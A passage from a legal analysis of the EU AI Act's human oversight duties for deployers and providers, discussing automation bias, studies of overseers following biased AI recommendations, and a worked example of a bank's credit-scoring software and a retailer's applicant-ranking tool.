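A leaked draft from January 2021 had gone further by requiring providers to specify organisational measures for oversight and users to carry them out. One measure was to ensure that overseers could decide not to use the system without fearing negative consequences. The Commission dropped this from the published proposal and instead emphasised users' discretion in organising their own resources.

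In the final Act of 2024, the legislators kept that discretion, now in Article 26(3), but turned the recital into a duty. Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The Act still doesn't expressly protect an overseer who disagrees with the system, but a loan officer whose manager punishes overrides hardly has the authority that Article 26(2) requires.

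### What overseers need

The Act does not define competence, training, authority or support. In a bank, competence might mean understanding consumer lending, and training might mean having learned how the bank's credit-scoring software fails. An officer with authority can approve a loan against the software's score. Support could include technical help and enough time to read the file.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary" competence, training, authority and support. What is necessary depends on the task, and Article 14(4) indicates what the task is by requiring the provider to design the system so that overseers can interpret its output correctly. If a bank appoints someone who doesn't know what a score of 620 means, that design is wasted and the bank has probably breached Article 26(2).

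The weapons literature is more specific about training. Boulanin and colleagues cite John Hawley, a specialist in human–machine interaction at the US Army Research Laboratory, who wants operators to know how a system works in its surroundings, when they can trust it and how to handle unusual cases. Without proper training, an operator is merely "a warm body at the system's control station". Training also has to continue, because people lose skills they don't practise. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary training, which can be read to include continued training, since a course they took five years ago may no longer be enough.

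The AI literacy duty in Article 4, which the 2026 amendment weakened, is less demanding than Article 26(2). Under the new text in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, firms need not guarantee any specific level of AI literacy for any individual. The legislators left the standard in Article 26(2) unchanged, but Article 26 will not apply to credit scoring or recruitment until December 2027. Until then, the Act requires a bank to support its loan officers' learning, but not to ensure they are competent. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties and human oversight, concludes that until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether a human fallback is real.

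### How supervision fails

Boulanin and colleagues describe humans as bad supervisors of autonomous systems by default, because their attention is neither constant nor consistent.

One problem is over-trust, or automation bias. The more reliable a system seems, the less carefully people monitor it, especially if they have other work to do at the same time, so better software can make supervision worse. An officer will probably keep looking for mistakes if credit-scoring software is wrong once in 20 cases, but may stop looking long before the next mistake if it is wrong once in 2,000.

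People can also trust a system too little. Frequent false alarms or a confusing display may lead them to ignore correct information or override the system for no good reason. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship with an Aegis air-defence system, which shot down a commercial aircraft, Iran Air Flight 655, in July 1988.

Passive supervisors can also lose track of the situation, so that in an emergency they can't work out quickly enough what is happening. Boulanin and colleagues blame this problem for two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which the American Patriot air-defence system was involved in killing friendly forces. The commander in charge of the Patriots asked how to establish vigilance at the right moment, after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

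This last problem matters more for systems that control electricity supply or road traffic, because loan officers rarely have to act in a panic. But a slower version of it can occur in a bank. Officers who have accepted the software's scores for three years may no longer be good at judging applications without them, which becomes a serious problem if the bank has to suspend the software.

### When approval becomes a rubber stamp

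Boulanin and colleagues distinguish four ways of involving a person in the choice of a target. A bank officer could likewise decide each application without a proposal from the software, choose from a list the software has drawn up, approve or reject each decision it proposes, or let it decide unless the officer vetoes the result. With a list or a proposed decision, the officer may just be rubber-stamping what the software has already decided.

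Articles 14 and 26 let deployers choose any of these arrangements unless the provider's instructions prescribe one. The main exception is that police using biometric identification may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

Data protection law is stricter than the AI Act about rubber-stamping. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether a lender's final decision rested decisively on an automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a loan decision can count as automated on this test even if the responsible person has real power to decide otherwise. A bank can therefore comply with Article 26(2) of the AI Act and still be subject to the restrictions on automated decisions.

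### Staffing, workload and time

Murphy and Burke's staffing formula requires one person per vehicle, one per payload and a safety officer, which makes seven people for three drones with one payload each. Errors go unnoticed when the team is too small, but a team that is too large coordinates less well and the military exposes more operators to danger than it needs to.

A bank has no vehicles or payloads, so it can't use this formula, and the AI Act has no equivalent for civilian systems. The Act's only staffing number is the two-person check on biometric identification in Article 14(5). It sets no maximum workload for overseers and no minimum time for a decision or an intervention.

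Suppose a bank receives 20,000 loan applications a year and has two officers who can each spend 1,320 hours a year reviewing them. They have just under eight minutes for each application. If one officer leaves and isn't replaced, the other has less than four. The remaining officer is as competent and well trained as before, and has the same authority. An inspector would have to argue that "necessary support" includes enough time. This is a reasonable reading, but the Act doesn't specify how many minutes are enough.

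Article 26(3) makes the argument harder because it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities. However, this freedom is for carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the manual requires ten minutes for each refusal, the bank can decide which officer does the work and when, but it can't cut the time to four minutes. The bank has much more discretion if the manual doesn't specify a time.

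### Who is responsible for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Under Article 14(4)(b), the provider must enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. But the over-reliance happens at the deployer's workplace, and the deployer controls many of its causes.

The table takes some of the causes that Laux and Ruschemeier list and compares them with the Act's duties.

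| Cause of over-reliance | Who can mainly change it | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the screen and presentation of the output | Provider | A design that enables awareness of the bias (Article 14(4)(b)) |
| Lack of training | Deployer | The "necessary" training (Article 26(2)) |
| Heavy workload or complex tasks | Deployer | No specific limit; perhaps part of the "necessary" support |
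| Tiredness | Deployer, through shifts and breaks | No specific rule |
| Lack of conscientiousness | Deployer, through its choice of staff | At most, part of the "necessary" competence |
| Lack of accountability for the outcome | Deployer | No specific rule |

Article 26(2) doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier consider it plausible to read the article together with Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness of the bias as far as they control its causes. This seems right, since a person who has never heard of over-reliance can hardly have the necessary training to oversee a system.

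But awareness may not be enough. Giving officers fewer files can reduce over-reliance without making them more aware of it. A provider might also treat its duty as mere notification and put a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They suggest that the harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research, and that ideally both providers and deployers should have to keep up with it.

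They also warn about the opposite error. To be safe, a provider might design its software so that overseers override it too often. Those mistakes would harm the bank and the applicants whom the software had correctly recommended for a loan.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. If that is right, the Act names the bias in the wrong place, or at least in only one of the two places it should.

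### Experiments with human overseers

The most relevant experiment tested the kind of people who would oversee AI systems under Article 26(2). In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. They first measured the effort and trustworthiness of 500 people in a laboratory and used the data to train two AI systems. One, a generic system optimised for accuracy, favoured men and Germans. They designed the other to be fair with regard to gender and nationality. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to, with or without a recommendation from one of the systems.

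Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination against women and Italians. The fair system led to less gender bias, but the participants' own prejudices still affected their choices. In interviews afterwards, participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

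This poses a difficulty for Article 26(2), because experience in hiring or lending evidently didn't make people good at noticing a biased system. But the experiment did not test whether training on that system and data on their own past decisions would have helped them. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend providing such data and guidelines on overriding the system, as well as monitoring the combined outcomes of human and AI decisions.

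In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues studied racial bias in hiring. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 528 people picked candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, with simulated AI recommendations. Each participant selected three of five candidates in each of four rounds, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The first round had no AI advice, and later rounds had neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice.

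Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI's advice was biased, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, according to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models. The equal rates without AI suggest that the advice, rather than the participants' existing preferences, caused most of the difference.

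In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how the organisation of work affects oversight. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. They randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether participants had to correct any error they flagged, and whether they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

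Participants who had to correct errors accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because rejecting one meant extra work. Bonuses had no consistent effect. A person's attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured a week earlier, was the strongest predictor of performance. Sceptical people found more errors and were more accurate, while those who favoured automation relied on it too much.

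Given the result about extra work, a bank discourages the interventions that Article 14(4)(d) is supposed to make possible if its officers must write a justification for every override but can accept a score with one click. Yet Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that systems let users justify their overrides, and a bank has good reasons to want a record. One solution would be to require an equally short explanation for a random sample of accepted scores.

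*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites similar evidence from medicine. In a crossover study, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance were due to automation bias.

These experiments all used artificial tasks, so they can't show how often real oversight fails. A loan officer who has to answer for bad loans may be more careful than a paid participant who never meets the applicant, but an officer with hundreds of files to get through may be less careful. The experiments do show that a human decision maker can be present and free to disagree, and still fail to correct a biased system.

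### The case for flexible duties

Defenders of Article 26 can reply that deployers differ too much for detailed rules. A recruitment agency with three employees, a hospital and a border authority need different forms of oversight. Ten minutes of review may be too short for a complicated mortgage and too long for a border check. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves think that rules prescribing specific awareness measures in advance for every use may miss important context. The weapons experts found no single mix of controls that suits every situation.

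Research also gives legislators few reliable remedies to prescribe. Beck and colleagues found no consistent benefit from giving overseers a bonus for accuracy, though the idea seems sensible. If the Act had made bonuses compulsory, firms would now be paying for a measure that may not work.

These are good arguments against fixing the same numbers for everyone, but much weaker ones against requiring each deployer to set and explain its own. A bank could record how many files an officer handles a day, how long a review takes and how often officers catch planted errors, then adjust the workload if the results were poor. A small agency could keep the same records on a single page.

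*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) contains a checklist that works partly in this way. It has questions on whether more than one person oversees each case, how overseers learn to interpret outputs, and whether their disagreements with the system feed into later updates. Firms can answer differently, but an inspector can check whether each answer is true. The Commission could include similar questions in its guidelines on Article 26, although the guidelines would not be binding.

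### Monitoring and suspension

Under Article 26(5), deployers must monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions for use. If they have reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use without undue delay and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The Act takes its concept of risk from EU product law, where risk means a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the intended purpose.

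A deployer that identifies a serious incident has to report it immediately. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A bank that discovers its software has been illegally discriminating against women would therefore have to report this, even though nobody was physically hurt.

The duty to suspend is probably the strongest part of control in use, because the deployer has to stop using the system and can't just write a report and carry on. It also applies when the bank has reason to suspect a risk, even without proof.

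Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system, not the people who oversee it. A bank might track the system's average score every week without ever checking whether its officers catch mistakes. Gaudeul and colleagues' results suggest that this would miss a large part of the problem, since discrimination can result when a biased system is paired with a person who goes along with it.

The duty to suspend also has a gap, because its wording covers only risks from using the system in accordance with the instructions. Suppose the instructions tell the bank's officers to review every refusal, but the officers approve refusals in batches without opening the files. The resulting risk comes from ignoring the instructions, so on a literal reading the duty doesn't apply. The bank would still be in breach of Article 26(1) and would have to correct its practice, but the Act doesn't expressly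 require it to stop using the system in the meantime.

Banks can fulfil the monitoring duty by following financial rules on internal governance, but they probably still have to suspend a risky system, because this exception mentions only monitoring.

### The four tests

On the first test, the Act clearly requires deployers to appoint suitable overseers, monitor the system and suspend it when necessary. It does not expressly require them to limit overseers' workload, give overseers enough time or measure how well overseers perform.

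The duties bind private and public deployers alike, so the supermarket chain that doesn't have to assess its impact on fundamental rights must still appoint competent overseers. Apart from the exemptions for older systems and machinery, a deployer has no duties under Article 26 if the provider concludes from its own assessment that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, and that conclusion stands. The provider can conclude this if, for instance, the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on such a system anyway.

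An inspector can check training records, job descriptions and whether officers may override a score without permission. It is much harder to prove that oversight was ineffective. If officers agree with the software in 99% of cases, the software may be excellent, or the officers may be approving its output without checking it. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision is rarely enough to demonstrate automation bias, and that re-enacting the work as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect authorities and courts to rely on expert testimony, for example from a psychologist who examines the time stamps of decisions. Fifty refusals in ten minutes would be fairly strong evidence that an officer was not reviewing the cases properly. Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but these may not record how long an officer spent on a file.

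Sometimes people cannot agree on what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss recruitment software whose provider considers selection fair if each minority group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If a company invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and fails the test. But inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, so an overseer could reasonably regard the selection as fair. An inspector would struggle to prove from this case alone that the overseer had relied too much on the software.

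The Act's general maximum fine applies to breaches of Article 26 but not Article 4, so the consequences of neglecting AI literacy depend on national law. Private lawsuits may add little pressure. In February 2025, the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have adapted civil procedure to the difficulties of AI evidence, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that no successor is planned. An applicant who suspects that a loan officer rubber-stamped a refusal would generally have to prove it under existing rules of evidence, using records that the bank holds.

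## Assessing what passes between provider and deployer

A bank's supervision of its credit-scoring software depends partly on the provider's instructions for use, which the bank must follow. The provider decides which checks to leave to the bank's officers and describes them in these instructions. A check can fail to reach the officers who are meant to perform it, even if both firms are competent.

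### One check, from the provider to the bank and back

Suppose the provider finds that its software is least reliable near a score of 620, the usual cut-off, often because someone has mistyped the applicant's income. It could build in an automatic comparison with the payslip, but instead it requires a bank officer to make the comparison whenever the score is between 600 and 640. Article 14(3)(b) allows this if the provider identifies the measure before sale and the measure is "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer".

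| Step | What can go wrong | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider identifies the check (Article 14(3)(b)) | The check targets the wrong error, or banks can't carry it out | Technical documentation that links the check to no known risk; no tests with loan officers |
| The provider describes it (Article 13(3)) | The description is vague | Officers who read the same passage pick different applications |
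| The bank carries it out (Article 26(1)) | The manual never reaches the officers, or they have no time | Far fewer recorded checks than scores between 600 and 640 |
| Experience returns to the provider (Article 72) | The bank reports nothing, or the provider ignores the reports | No reports on file; the same instructions after repeated complaints |

For AI agents, Baum and colleagues similarly distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and link each to a different responsibility. In the bank's case, the provider is responsible for identifying and describing the check, the bank for carrying it out, and both for the feedback.

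A sensible check can still be impractical. The provider may have assumed that 5% of scores would fall between 600 and 640. For 20,000 applications a year, that means 1,000 checks, or 250 hours at 15 minutes each. If 25% of this bank's scores fall in that range, the 5,000 checks take 1,250 hours, nearly all of the 1,320 hours an officer in the earlier example has for reviews.

An authority would probably judge whether the check is "appropriate" by considering the banks the provider could expect as customers, since the provider has to choose the check before sale. This bank can't drop the check, because Article 26(3) lets it organise the work but not skip it. It can hire someone, use the software for fewer loans or persuade the provider to change the instructions, though the Act has no procedure for that last option.

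Article 13(2) requires instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and it is hard to be both concise and complete. "Take care with borderline scores" is concise, but an officer can't tell which scores it covers. An inspector could test an instruction like this by giving five officers the same 100 applications and asking which need a check. If their answers differ widely, the instruction isn't clear.

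Under Article 26(1), the bank must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows the instructions, so keeping the manual on file is not enough. Breaches at this step can be easy to prove. If the instructions require a payslip check for every score between 600 and 640, and the log contains 5,000 such scores but the bank has records of only 600 checks, the bank has little defence.

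Feedback from deployers to the provider is the weakest step. Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system that collects and reviews experience with the AI system to correct problems, using data that may come from deployers or other sources. Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform the provider "where relevant". Suppose the officers find that the payslip check almost never reveals an error, while many bad scores result from missing rent payments. The provider needs to know this, but it isn't a serious incident, and the bank may decide that it isn't relevant enough to report.

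Banks may also have an excuse for not informing the provider that other deployers lack. Complying with certain financial rules satisfies a bank's monitoring duty, but it is unclear whether it also satisfies the duty to inform the provider. Those rules give a bank little reason to contact the provider.

The provider's duties are firmer once it knows about a problem. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes, working with the reporting deployer if there is one. A provider with no monitoring system risks the general maximum fine, because Articles 16 and 17 make monitoring part of its quality management. It is much harder to fault a provider that has a monitoring system but receives no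 reports.

### Conditions that the instructions leave out

Suppose the bank is near a border and many of its applicants earn wages in another currency. The instructions don't mention foreign income. Lawyers could argue for at least three views of what the bank owes these applicants.

The most convenient view for the bank is that it owes applicants with foreign income nothing extra, since it can't breach an instruction that doesn't exist. Article 13(3) requires the provider to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy or create risks. Foreign income is foreseeable, so the omission is the provider's fault. This view gives deployers certainty, which matters when a breach could cost millions. But if the provider could not have foreseen a condition, nobody would be responsible for it, even if the bank saw it every day.

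One could instead treat any condition of use that the provider leaves out as forbidden. The intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies, so an unspecified condition would fall outside it. This would protect the cross-border workers from unreliable scores. However, no manual can list every condition, and a bank could be in breach after opening a branch in a town with an unusual employer.

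The text best supports a view between these two. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence and support, and it doesn't limit this to what the manual covers. The bank would have to make sure its officers can assess foreign incomes, even if the manual doesn't cover this. The article's history also supports this view, since adding this separate duty to the 2021 proposal would have achieved little if the bank were still responsible only for what the manual covers.

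The best textual argument for the convenient view is that Article 26(5) requires monitoring only "on the basis of the instructions for use". Even on the middle view, a bank doesn't have to find out how well the scores work for cross-border workers before relying on them. A cautious bank would ask the provider in writing and have officers decide those workers' applications from the file until the provider answers.

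### What armed forces do before a weapon reaches its users

Armed forces also rely on work others did earlier, and Boulanin and colleagues describe how control should develop from one stage to the next. Under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, states must review whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous weapon, this review provides an initial assessment of how much human control its users will need. Boulanin and colleagues want reviewers to start early and help engineers turn legal requirements into design decisions. They also suggest including such requirements in procurement handbooks, such as Sweden's handbook on system safety.

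Before certification, engineers test the whole weapon and its individual components to establish how predictable and reliable it is. These tests are limited because nobody can foresee how the weapon will behave in every situation.

User trials examine whether the design meets the needs of the people who will operate the weapon. If the designers planned for a supervisor to veto attacks from a screen, for example, a trial can show whether real operators stay mentally involved, understand what the weapon is doing and trust it to the right degree. If they don't, the armed forces can change the form of control before deployment.

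Commanders and operators take over only after this earlier work, and they still have to make their own decisions. Boulanin and colleagues argue that human involvement at earlier stages "cannot be a substitute" for control at the point of use, because users have to judge the specific attack. A legal reviewer can conclude that a weapon is lawful against warships on the open sea, but can't know whether a fishing boat will be nearby when it is used.

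After an attack, the armed forces assess the weapon's effects and draw lessons for later use. Article 72 similarly requires a provider to learn from deployers' experience.

### Whether the Act requires a user trial

The conformity assessment is the closest civilian equivalent of the legal review. The main difference is that a state reviews a weapon its own forces will use, while most providers of Annex III systems assess a product they want to sell. The Act also requires testing before sale, but it has no real equivalent of a user trial in the deployer's own setting.

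Several provisions come close to requiring a trial of the system with the deployer before use, but none does. Article 60 lets providers test certain systems in real-world conditions before sale, but doesn't oblige them to, and the test may take place at an organisation other than the one that later uses the system. The fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 is a written exercise. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before they use a high-risk system at the workplace. The workers may well point out problems, but nobody has to let them try the system first.

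A provider could use its instructions to require a user trial, for example by having each bank run the software alongside its normal procedure for four weeks. Officers would decide 500 applications without seeing the scores and then compare the results. If the provider included the trial as an oversight measure under Article 14(3)(b), Article 26(1) would oblige the bank to carry it out. In the example above, about 125 of the 500 scores would fall between 600 and 640, so the bank would discover the excessive workload before it affected any applicant.

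Providers have a commercial reason not to do this, because customers prefer software they can use immediately. It seems a stretch to read Article 26(1) as already requiring a trial whenever a deployer can't otherwise know whether its staff can follow the instructions, since the article requires only "appropriate" measures and doesn't mention testing.

Cost is the obvious objection to a general duty. A recruitment agency with three employees can't run a four-week study, though it could try the software on 20 old applications in an afternoon. A bank that builds its own software can meet the duty more easily, because it can carry out the provider's tests with its own officers.

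### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. In the first case, the deployer and the original provider can divide the obligations differently by contract.

The rule on modifications can discourage useful adaptation. A bank whose customers are mainly seasonal workers might retrain its credit-scoring software on its own loan data. This could make the scores more reliable, but it could also make the bank a provider, which would have to carry out its own conformity assessment. The bank avoids this if the original provider planned for such retraining in the initial assessment, because the Act doesn't count foreseen changes as substantial modifications.

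The rule on changes of purpose covers only systems that were not already high-risk. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants and then uses it to choose whom to dismiss has moved from one high-risk use to another. The employer breaches the instructions and therefore Article 26(1), but it probably doesn't become a provider if it leaves the software unchanged.

General-purpose chatbots are the more common problem. Suppose a company's HR department pastes CVs into one and asks it to reject the weaker half. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so if the chatbot was not already a high-risk system, the company becomes the provider of one. It then needs technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment, and it must write instructions for its own recruiters. Without help from the chatbot's developer, the company will hardly be able to describe the training data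 or the known errors.

It isn't clear how much use it takes to change a system's purpose. The Act also recognises reasonably foreseeable misuse, which covers uses outside the intended purpose that result from predictable human behaviour. One recruiter pasting a CV into a chatbot against company policy looks like misuse, but a department that uses a standard prompt for every vacancy has more plausibly given the chatbot a new purpose.

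The original provider must cooperate with the new one. The European Commission's *Article 25*, a consolidated text, includes the 2026 amendment's additions to this duty. The original provider must, where relevant, supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

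### The Commission's draft guidelines

Whether the employer or the chatbot company is the provider depends largely on how the chatbot company describes its product. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, providers should describe a system's functions and intended uses unambiguously. If their documents present a system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

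A chatbot company cannot exclude recruitment with just a sentence in its terms of service if its advertisements show the chatbot sorting CVs. The company would then be the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer would be an ordinary deployer.

Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls this a "very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules. The practical effect may be smaller, because a chatbot company can avoid the rules by consistently excluding high-risk uses in all its material.

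The more clearly the chatbot company forbids using its chatbot for recruitment, the more likely an employer who ignores this is to become the provider, and the less help the employer can demand. Article 25(4) separately requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. The employer could try to rely on that, but a company that has forbidden the use is unlikely to sign. Most employers would therefore be sensible not to use such a chatbot for recruitment, which may be what the legislators wanted.

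The Commission reads vague documents broadly so that providers can't escape their duties. This doesn't show that a deployer may rely on a system in conditions that nobody has considered. Applying the Commission's approach to the cross-border workers is therefore a weak basis for concluding that a use is allowed unless the provider excludes it.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. As of early December 2026, they still appear to be a draft. The Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by a compliance company.

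The draft leaves the obligations of providers and deployers to later guidelines, which don't seem to have appeared either. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission text, also lists planned guidelines on Article 25, on substantial modifications and on a voluntary template for post-market monitoring. Companies therefore have no official answer yet on what a deployer must do when the instructions leave something out.

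### Systems that the provider hosts

The example has so far assumed that the bank's software stays the same after the sale. But many providers run their software on their own servers and customers use it over the internet, so a provider can change the system while the bank is using it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, treats frequent change as a fact that regulators must recognise for the Act to work.

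The Act is fairly clear about two kinds of change. Under Article 13(3)(c), the instructions must describe any change the provider planned at the time of the initial conformity assessment. A change the provider did not plan is a substantial modification if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, and the system then needs a new assessment.

Many updates are neither planned in this way nor substantial. Suppose the provider recalibrates the software so that a score of 620 now means a 5% risk of default instead of 8%. The new version may be just as accurate and fully compliant. But a bank that keeps its cut-off at 620 will refuse people it would have accepted before the update, and its officers will check payslips around the wrong level of risk.

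The Act doesn't expressly require the provider to warn the bank before such an update. The instructions must be correct and, where applicable, help deployers interpret the output, so the provider arguably has to revise them when the meaning of a score changes. Posting the revision on a website doesn't help much if no officer reads it. A large bank can negotiate a notice period and the right to test each new version, while a small lender usually has to accept the provider's standard terms.

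Hosting also affects who holds the evidence. Each firm has to keep automatic logs only to the extent that it controls them, so with a hosted system the provider may be the only one keeping them. Under Article 21, an authority can request access to those logs, but the bank has no such right under Article 26, even if it suspects that an update caused its sudden rise in refusals.

An employer that has become the provider of a recruitment system built on another company's chatbot is in a worse position. If the chatbot company replaces the underlying model, the employer's conformity assessment describes a system that no longer exists. A written agreement under Article 25(4) could require advance notice, but only if the employer can get the chatbot company to sign one.

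Hosting also has advantages, because it makes feedback and control by design easier. If the provider can see how often officers override a score, it needn't wait for banks to report problems. It can withdraw a faulty version from every customer within hours, or block the software from scoring business loans. But hosting leaves the bank less sure what it is using. Boulanin and colleagues argue that users of weapons need reasonable certainty about a system's effects, which a commander would hardly have if the manufacturer could change the target profile overnight. A bank could regain some of that certainty by recording which version produced each score and repeating a short trial after every major update, although the Act doesn't expressly require either.

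## A worked example of software that ranks job applicants

This case and all its numbers are invented. A furniture retailer buys a tool that ranks job applicants. The provider first sold the tool in January 2028, so the high-risk duties apply. The provider tested it only on applicants for warehouse jobs, and the retailer used it for those jobs without trouble. In autumn 2028, the retailer starts using the tool for office jobs.

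The tool works much like the recruitment software described in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. It extracts details such as qualifications and past jobs from each CV and turns them into a list of numbers. It then scores applicants by how closely their lists match the list for the job description. A recruiter chooses from a shortlist of the applicants with the highest scores.

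Another company developed the language model inside the tool. As the same paper explains, such a company has to give the provider only a high-level description of the model, while the authorities can get fuller documentation. So much of what the provider knows about the tool's errors comes from its own tests, which didn't include applicants for office jobs.

According to the manual, the software's intended purpose is to rank job applicants. The chapter on accuracy mentions that all the test applicants wanted warehouse jobs. Ranking applicants for office jobs is therefore within the intended purpose but outside the tested setting.

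### Whether the high-risk duties apply

Point 4(a) of Annex III classifies recruitment systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines give an automated ranking tool as an example. The tool counts as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its ranking is a primary input for their decisions. The retailer therefore can't avoid the deployer duties by having a recruiter sign every rejection.

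Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), the Commission's examples include software that only extracts information from CVs. But the provider can't exempt part of its tool by splitting it into a CV reader and a scoring program, because the Commission would assess the two as a single system. The tool also very probably profiles applicants, which rules out the exemption.

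The retailer is an ordinary private employer, so it doesn't have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, but it would normally need a data protection impact assessment.

### The duties and the evidence for them

The table covers the main duties in this case.

| Layer | Moment | Duty | Who owes it | Evidence an auditor would ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control by design | Design | Test on data that represent the intended applicants (Article 10(3)); reduce known risks (Article 9(5)) | Provider | Error rates for each type of job; the risk file's entry on untested jobs |
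| Control by design | Deployment | EMPTY: no express duty to limit job types, numbers or duration | Nobody | None |
| Control by design | Use | Keep accuracy consistent (Article 15(1)); correct a tool that breaches the Act (Article 20) | Provider | Version history; test results after each update |
| Control by context | Design | State the purpose and the known circumstances that affect accuracy (Article 13(3)) | Provider | The passage in the manual on the tested jobs |
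| Control by context | Deployment | EMPTY, unless the manual limits the types of job (Article 26(1)) | Nobody in this case | None |
| Control by context | Use | Supply relevant and representative input data, as far as the retailer controls it (Article 26(4)) | Retailer | A sample of the applications, compared with the manual |
| Control in use | Design | Enable recruiters to understand, override and stop the tool (Article 14(4)) | Provider | Trials with recruiters; a working override |
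| Control in use | Deployment | Appoint competent, trained recruiters with authority and support (Article 26(2)) | Retailer | Training records; hours set aside for reviews |
| Control in use | Use | Monitor the tool and suspend it if necessary (Article 26(5)); tell applicants about it (Article 26(11)) | Retailer | Record of overrides; dates of any suspension; the notice to applicants |

Both empty cells concern deployment, when the retailer decides to use a warehouse tool for office jobs. An auditor can ask whether anyone compared the two groups of applicants, but the retailer can answer no without admitting a breach.

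The provider has probably breached Article 10(3), because test data from warehouse applicants are hardly "sufficiently representative" of job applicants in general. If the manual had limited the tool to warehouse jobs, the provider's data would have fitted that purpose, and the retailer would have breached Article 26(1) by ranking office applicants. Either way, one of the two firms is probably in breach, but the retailer can still start ranking office applicants before anyone has checked how well the tool works for them.

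### Questions to ask the provider

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* contains 488 questions, which researchers developed with the compliance and software teams of a bank. They cover the Act's design requirements and are meant for providers, so the retailer would have to put them to its supplier, ideally before buying the tool. These are the most useful ones here, in simplified form:

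- Do the assumptions behind the test data also hold for other kinds of job?
- How does the tool record unexpected uses? The paper's example is a tool for screening engineers that someone applies to executives.
- What do the instructions tell recruiters to do with a CV from someone outside the tested groups?
- Does the tool withhold a score if an application doesn't fit the target population?
- If the provider leaves some checks to recruiters, are those checks feasible?
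- How do recruiters learn that the difference between two scores is too small to mean anything?

In this case, an honest provider would have to answer the first question with "we don't know" and the fourth with "no". A careful buyer would then not use the tool for office jobs, at least until it had tested it on some old applications.

The questions follow the provider's duties, so they cover the retailer's own arrangements only indirectly. The retailer should also ask how many rejected applications a recruiter will read, who chooses which ones, and how many mistakes would make it stop using the tool. The researchers haven't yet tested the questions in user studies, so it isn't known how often the questions reveal a problem that a company would otherwise have missed.

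### How many qualified people the tool rejects

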